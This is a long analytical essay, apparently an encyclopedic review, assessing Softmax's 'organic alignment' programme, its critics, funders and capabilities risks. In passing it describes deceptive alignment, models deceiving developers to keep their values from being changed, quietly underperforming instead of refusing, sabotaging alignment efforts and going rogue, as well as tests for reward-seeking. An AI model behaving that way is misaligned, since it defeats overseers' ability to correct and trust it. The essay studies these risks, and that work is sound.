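Another reader of the same post pointed out that human groups, which align organically, have also produced Stalin and Mao. The usual explanation is that power corrupts, but the reader thought such rulers could also be examples of deceptive alignment, in which an agent acts as if it shares the group's goals while waiting to pursue its own. The difference matters to developers because early testing might expose an agent that was hiding its goals from the start, but would miss one whose values changed only after it gained power.

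Shear did not address these examples in either interview, but some of his remarks bear on them. He expects some AIs to go wrong and wants others to police them. He also told McKenzie that a country is safer when its soldiers care about it more than about the chain of command. He thinks soldiers normally follow orders because they believe this serves the country, but that most American soldiers would choose America over the chain of command if the two conflicted.

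The history of tyranny supports this argument. Stalin and Mao needed huge numbers of people to carry out their orders, and an army of perfectly obedient AIs would remove the chance that those people might refuse. But both men held power until they died, so people's ability to refuse does not guarantee that they will do so in time. Loyalty to the country can also motivate a coup, whose leaders often say they are saving the nation. Shear's description of care does not ensure that an AI would stop at limiting power, as a soldier does by refusing to fire on a crowd, rather than seize it.

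The reader's other objection was that AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the larger whole. Shapira made a similar argument in a Twitter reply to Shear, which he read out to Labenz. He argued that cells cooperate because they need each other and no single cell can take over, so the comparison holds only while humans can do something for an AI better than it can do it for itself. He asked why an AI would align with humans after that, when they would essentially be "a waste product".

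Shear's account of why members of a group want it to flourish does not easily answer this objection. He told McKenzie that the desire follows automatically from depending on the group. If so, an AI that stopped depending on humans would lose that reason to want them to flourish. He described a different basis for care to Krier, saying he hopes AIs will learn that everything that lives, knows itself and wants to thrive deserves the chance to do so, and will correctly infer that this includes people. Such concern could survive the end of dependence. But it is a moral principle that goes well beyond mutual need, and Softmax has not yet shown that its training would teach it.

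Shear also thinks that people would have to treat AIs as members of the group. An agent judges whether it belongs partly by how the others treat it, so AIs that people treated as slaves would correctly infer that they were outsiders. He does not ask anyone to treat Claude as a friend now, because current models lack the training and the capacity for this kind of membership. The advice is sensible for later systems if their loyalty does depend on how people treat them. But human safety would then depend on how billions of people behaved towards AI, and some would certainly behave badly.

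Shapira's second, more general objection was that increasing an AI's intelligence tends to turn it into a powerful optimiser of some goal, which will be the wrong one unless people set it from above. He could not see how Softmax's approach would avoid this. Shear claims the opposite, that intelligence helps an agent stay in the group, and neither man offered measurements to settle the question. Shapira welcomed research on getting an AI's idea of itself to include more than its own code, and said he was open to changing his mind. He was still not convinced in September 2025, according to the description of Doom Debates' *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake* (2025), a short interview with Shear.

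### How anyone would know that an AI cares

Care, as Shear defines it, is difficult to test. He told Krier that it comes before goals and values and cannot be put into words. He described it as a weighting of how much different states of the world matter to an agent. For example, he cares about his son in that he pays close attention to the states his son could be in. People can also care intensely about their enemies and wish them harm, so Shear added that an AI would have to like people as well.

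He guessed that care is basically like reward. An animal would care about a state to the degree that it correlates with survival and reproduction, and a trained AI to the degree that it correlates with success in training. This is a plausible account of where care comes from, but it makes care very similar to reward-seeking. An agent might attend to its teammates' welfare because that welfare has come to matter to it, or because it expects to earn points.

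The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 suggests how researchers might tell an AI that cares from one that obeys. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains the problem with a coding example. Suppose researchers lead a model to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact alternative to writing a loop, and the model begins to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that the user likes them too. Researchers separate these explanations by training the model on invented documents that lead it to believe the grader and the user want different things.

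The same approach could measure other dispositions that a model might disguise when it recognises a test. Softmax could lead an agent to believe that its scorer rewards one outcome while its teammates need another. If the agent consistently chose the outcome its teammates needed, that would be better evidence of care than a high team score. An agent trained only in games might not learn from documents, but the method requires only some way to change the agent's beliefs.

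That evidence would still come from situations in which the agent could do little damage. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the problem of an AI faking good motives from the problem of ensuring that real ones carry over safely the first time a failure would be critical. An AI could honestly pass every test of care and still apply that care badly once it had far more power. The essay also describes how an AI with long-term goals might respect all its scruples and still go rogue by the nearest route they leave open.

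People can respond to an AI's refusal only if they can see it. An AI that disagreed with a task might quietly do it badly instead of saying no, and its developers could mistake the poor work for a lack of skill. If it objects openly, people can reconsider the request or look for a fault in its values. Shear's argument therefore requires an AI that both cares and is honest about its refusals.

Shear expects Softmax's first successes to care at the level of an animal, such as a digital guard dog that watches a computer for scams, and does not know whether an AI can ever care as a person does. He says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, is more pessimistic. Shear endorsed Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and agrees that trying to steer a superhuman tool would be fatal. He says Yudkowsky accepts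 that an AI that cared about people would work in theory but thinks Softmax has no chance of building one. Shear stressed that this was only his impression from talking to Yudkowsky, and conceded that Yudkowsky could be right. If Yudkowsky is right, the only safe option left among Shear's own four cases is not to build superhuman AI, which Shear called unrealistic.

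## Supporters, commercial incentives and the capabilities question

Softmax's supporters support it for different reasons. Some think organic alignment is the right method. Others want researchers to try a wider variety of ideas, and some agree with Shear's criticism of the large labs but don't share his confidence in organic alignment.

### Support for the method

One LessWrong commenter said they were far more optimistic about organic alignment than any other approach. They ranked it above mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to work out what it is doing, because they thought interpretability was too narrow to restrain a sophisticated AI. The two can be used together, since interpretability is a way of inspecting a system and organic alignment is a way of training one. For example, Softmax could use interpretability to check whether its agents care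 about each other.

The commenter also proposed an experiment that would reward language models for the well-being of other creatures, because a model can write text that is correct as language and still leaves the reader worse off. A model would look after a colony of bees, mice or even humans, simulated or alive, over a long period. The commenter expected current models to do this well after some extra training. The purpose would be to make caretaking a habit and to test on a small scale the assumption that an advanced AI would develop altruism.

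Softmax's agents are supposed to care about a group because they depend on it, whereas a model trained to look after bees or mice wouldn't depend on them. That could be an advantage if AIs stop needing humans. But somebody would have to choose a measure of the animals' well-being, and the model would learn to raise that measure. If the measure were how calm the mice are, the model could score highly by sedating them. A good keeper also makes decisions for its animals, and most people don't want an AI to treat them that way.

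*Alignment first, intelligence later* supports organic alignment because the method starts with alignment and adds intelligence later. A sceptical reader suggested a reason for that order, which is that an AI that became capable before it was aligned might sabotage attempts to align it. The reader was open to this argument but could not tell whether the piece was making it. The argument is a reason to start alignment early with any method, and conventional developers could also align a model at each stage of its training.

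The author says they do not represent Softmax. The funding they disclosed means that the most enthusiastic post about the company is not an independent assessment, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### Support for variety and for the criticism

Labenz's support is broader. In his introduction on The Cognitive Revolution, he wrote that recent models had behaved in many surprising ways, including using deception to keep their values from being changed. This persuaded him that AIs are best understood at least partly as creatures. He does not expect clear answers about AI consciousness soon, but he is increasingly excited about what he calls mutual alignment, in which people teach AIs to care about them and try to work out how to care for AIs properly.

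He endorsed a family of approaches that includes Softmax's, and he cited no result from Softmax. His main evidence also supports the critics. A model that deceives its developers to protect its values may be more like a creature than a tool, but it is also what people who want corrigible AI are trying to prevent.

People can want more variety in alignment research even if they think Softmax will probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all other approaches together have a 40% chance of making advanced AI safe, and that Softmax has an independent 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40% plus 5% of the remaining 60%, or 43%. An increase of three percentage points would be a lot for a company of about two dozen people. Shapira takes a similar position, welcoming some of the research but rejecting the plan as a whole.

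Agreement with Shear's criticism is even weaker support for Softmax's program. Krier and Yudkowsky each accept part of the criticism, but Krier would keep AI as a tool, and Yudkowsky, according to Shear, expects Softmax to fail.

### The named collaborators

Softmax's website has named eleven people and one organisation as collaborators. Several of them study how living or thinking systems organise themselves:

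- Michael Levin, the biologist in whose laboratory Goldstein worked
- Chris Fields, who studies the physics of information and cognition
- Denis Noble, a physiologist known for his models of the heart
- Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who developed the theory behind the Causal Emergence measure that Softmax sponsored
- Ryan Smith, who builds mathematical models of mental illness
- Dalton Sakthivadivel, who works on the mathematics of self-organising systems

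Ken Stanley and Jeff Clune are AI researchers known for open-ended learning, in which programs keep producing new behaviour instead of working towards one target. The others are the Oxford scientist Andrew Briggs, the philosopher Ken Wilber, the author Perry Marshall and the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, which combines Buddhist thought with research on minds and AI.

The list of collaborators shows that Softmax takes its biological ideas to people who know the subject, but not that any of them thinks the whole plan is likely to work. Someone could help Softmax measure when a group has become a whole without having a view on whether that whole would treat humans well. Levin studies how cells cooperate, while the dispute is over whether ideas about cells apply to superhuman AI.

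### Who owns and funds Softmax

Softmax describes itself as an independent research lab supported by "a small group of individuals and organizations" that share its goal. Its home page does not name them. The best evidence of an investor is Plural's *Softmax*, a portfolio entry on the venture capital firm's website. Softmax's staff page also lists David Langer, the founder and managing partner of Lionheart Ventures, another venture capital firm, as a board member. Investors often take board seats, but the page does not mention an investment by Lionheart.

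Deep Tech Week's *Softmax*, an events directory entry, says the company raised an undisclosed amount in 2025 from investors including Plural, Lionheart and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). This secondary source is the only evidence that a16z invested. The firm produced the podcast on which Shear debated Krier, and its *Emmett Shear on building AI that actually cares* promotes the episode as offering "a surprisingly hopeful vision". If the directory is right, a16z was publicising a company in which it had a stake, though the episode still gave Krier plenty of time to disagree.

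Softmax's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in February 2026, gives the company's legal name as Softmax, Inc. It is therefore a corporation, presumably run for profit, since venture firms invest in the hope of a return. Public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, may also use "Inc.," so only the company's charter would show whether Softmax is one.

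Softmax's home, mission and staff pages contain no binding safety commitment, such as a published threshold at which it must pause training or a rule that lets an outside body stop it. The mission page sets out a staged plan, but the company can change it at any time. Such commitments are less urgent for a company that works on games than for one training the most powerful models. But Softmax hopes eventually to build agents at least as capable as people, and a commitment is easier to make before anyone stands to profit from breaking it.

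### Pressure to ship products

An early press report described Softmax as part research lab and part aspiring money maker. Shear told Krier that he is not running the company out of a need to make a lot of money. He called alignment the most interesting problem in the universe, and said that for the first time in his career he would be glad if someone beat his company to a solution.

Even if Shear is sincere, his motives do not bind his investors or a future chief executive. He has also suggested products, including a digital guard dog that he thinks would be useful even if it were less intelligent than existing tools. He would also redesign chatbots to take part in group chats. A chatbot that talks to one person tends to mirror that person, which he thinks can draw people into an unhealthy spiral, but it cannot mirror five people at once.

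Softmax may have had no business model at first. TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview, reports Shear as saying that the company had none yet and might sell its research infrastructure if it proved valuable. The summary compares this to drug research, where a company must discover something before it can sell it. A machine summary can misreport a speaker, so this needs confirmation, but Softmax has since opened its infrastructure to the public. Its home page offers free hosting for new games and lists no prices. Its privacy policy mentions payments and marketing, as such policies often do.

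This shows that Softmax has shipped a product, but it doesn't show that investors pressed it to. The platform could also serve the research. According to Softmax's *Platform overview*, the company runs each uploaded player against chosen opponents and produces results and logs. Its privacy policy allows it to train AI on information it collects from users. Outsiders who build games and players could cheaply supply much of the variety that Shear's surrogate model for cooperation would need.

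Softmax's product and research would conflict if the games that attract players were not the games that teach care. Its home page invites users to climb the rankings and "get to the top", which is a good way to attract competitive people. A popular league in which agents gained nothing by winning at a teammate's expense would be more reassuring.

### Whether the work mainly advances capabilities

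AI researchers use "capabilities" to mean what a system can do, as opposed to whether it does what is good for people. The LessWrong commenter who questioned Shear on Twitter thought his direction might be valuable but saw "a chance that this direction is mostly useful for capabilities."

Softmax acknowledges that its agents will become more capable. Its mission page describes the plan as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way." The disagreement is therefore about whether alignment would lead. Softmax would have to establish at each stage that its agents were aligned before making them more powerful, and it has not published a test for this.

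There is good evidence, much of it from Shear, that the research could advance capabilities. He told Krier that Softmax focuses on technical alignment, the ability to infer goals and act on them. He treats choosing good goals as a separate question, and thinks AI developers are much worse at the technical part. An AI needs these skills to be a good teammate and would also need them to deceive people well.

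Shear's case for multi-agent training also suggests that it would make models more capable. He said that developers mostly train models in orderly settings, such as mathematics, coding or a conversation with one person who gives clear assignments. The models therefore overfit, learning the details of their training too closely and coping badly with anything messier. Other agents are unpredictable, so an agent surrounded by them has to learn something more general. If Shear is right, every AI developer would want this kind of training, including those with no interest in organic alignment. Shear also said that current models don't know when to join in a group chat and that group conversations would provide richer training data, so his safer chatbot would also be a better product.

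The clearest evidence is the platform. Softmax tells users that its goal is to "level up your coding agent". They can compare Claude with OpenAI's Codex, improve an agent's memory, train their own model or have an optimiser search for improvements automatically. These services are meant to make agents more capable, and any benefit to alignment depends on what the games happen to teach.

None of this shows that Softmax has sped up AI progress. It is tiny compared with the leading labs, and it has published no experiment showing that its training makes agents more capable or makes them care. Agarwal also argues that a world of many interacting AI agents may arrive whatever Softmax does. Even a single dominant AI would have to deal with people, companies and governments, so somebody should study how such a group can keep cooperating.

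That argument works only if Softmax contributes more to safety than to the danger, and nobody has measured either effect. In the example with invented numbers, Softmax's 5% chance of success raised the total chance of safety from 40% to 43%. If its research also sped up AI enough to reduce the other approaches' chance from 40% to below about 37%, safety would be less likely than without Softmax.

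### Publicity ahead of results

Softmax has publicised its ideas before producing results to support them. In the November 2025 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, Shear said the company had made "some really interesting progress" but did not describe a result. Plural's page says Softmax is building a mathematical theory of organic alignment, but no title in Softmax's list of essays and research suggests a finished one. Two of the eight items, which Shear wrote with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, have subtitles about how language resembles reality and why reality refuses "To Be One Thing".

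It would be unfair to infer that the company is deliberately exaggerating. Shear told Krier that he goes on podcasts to spread a message, and that he hopes above all that Softmax will get people to focus on how to build an AI that cares. He doesn't need to wait for results to do that, and he has also been open about his doubts.

A LessWrong commenter wrote that one interview had disappointed them and that they were starting to think Shear had not thought the plan through. They had the impression that the beauty of multicellular life had distracted him into assuming AI would work the same way.
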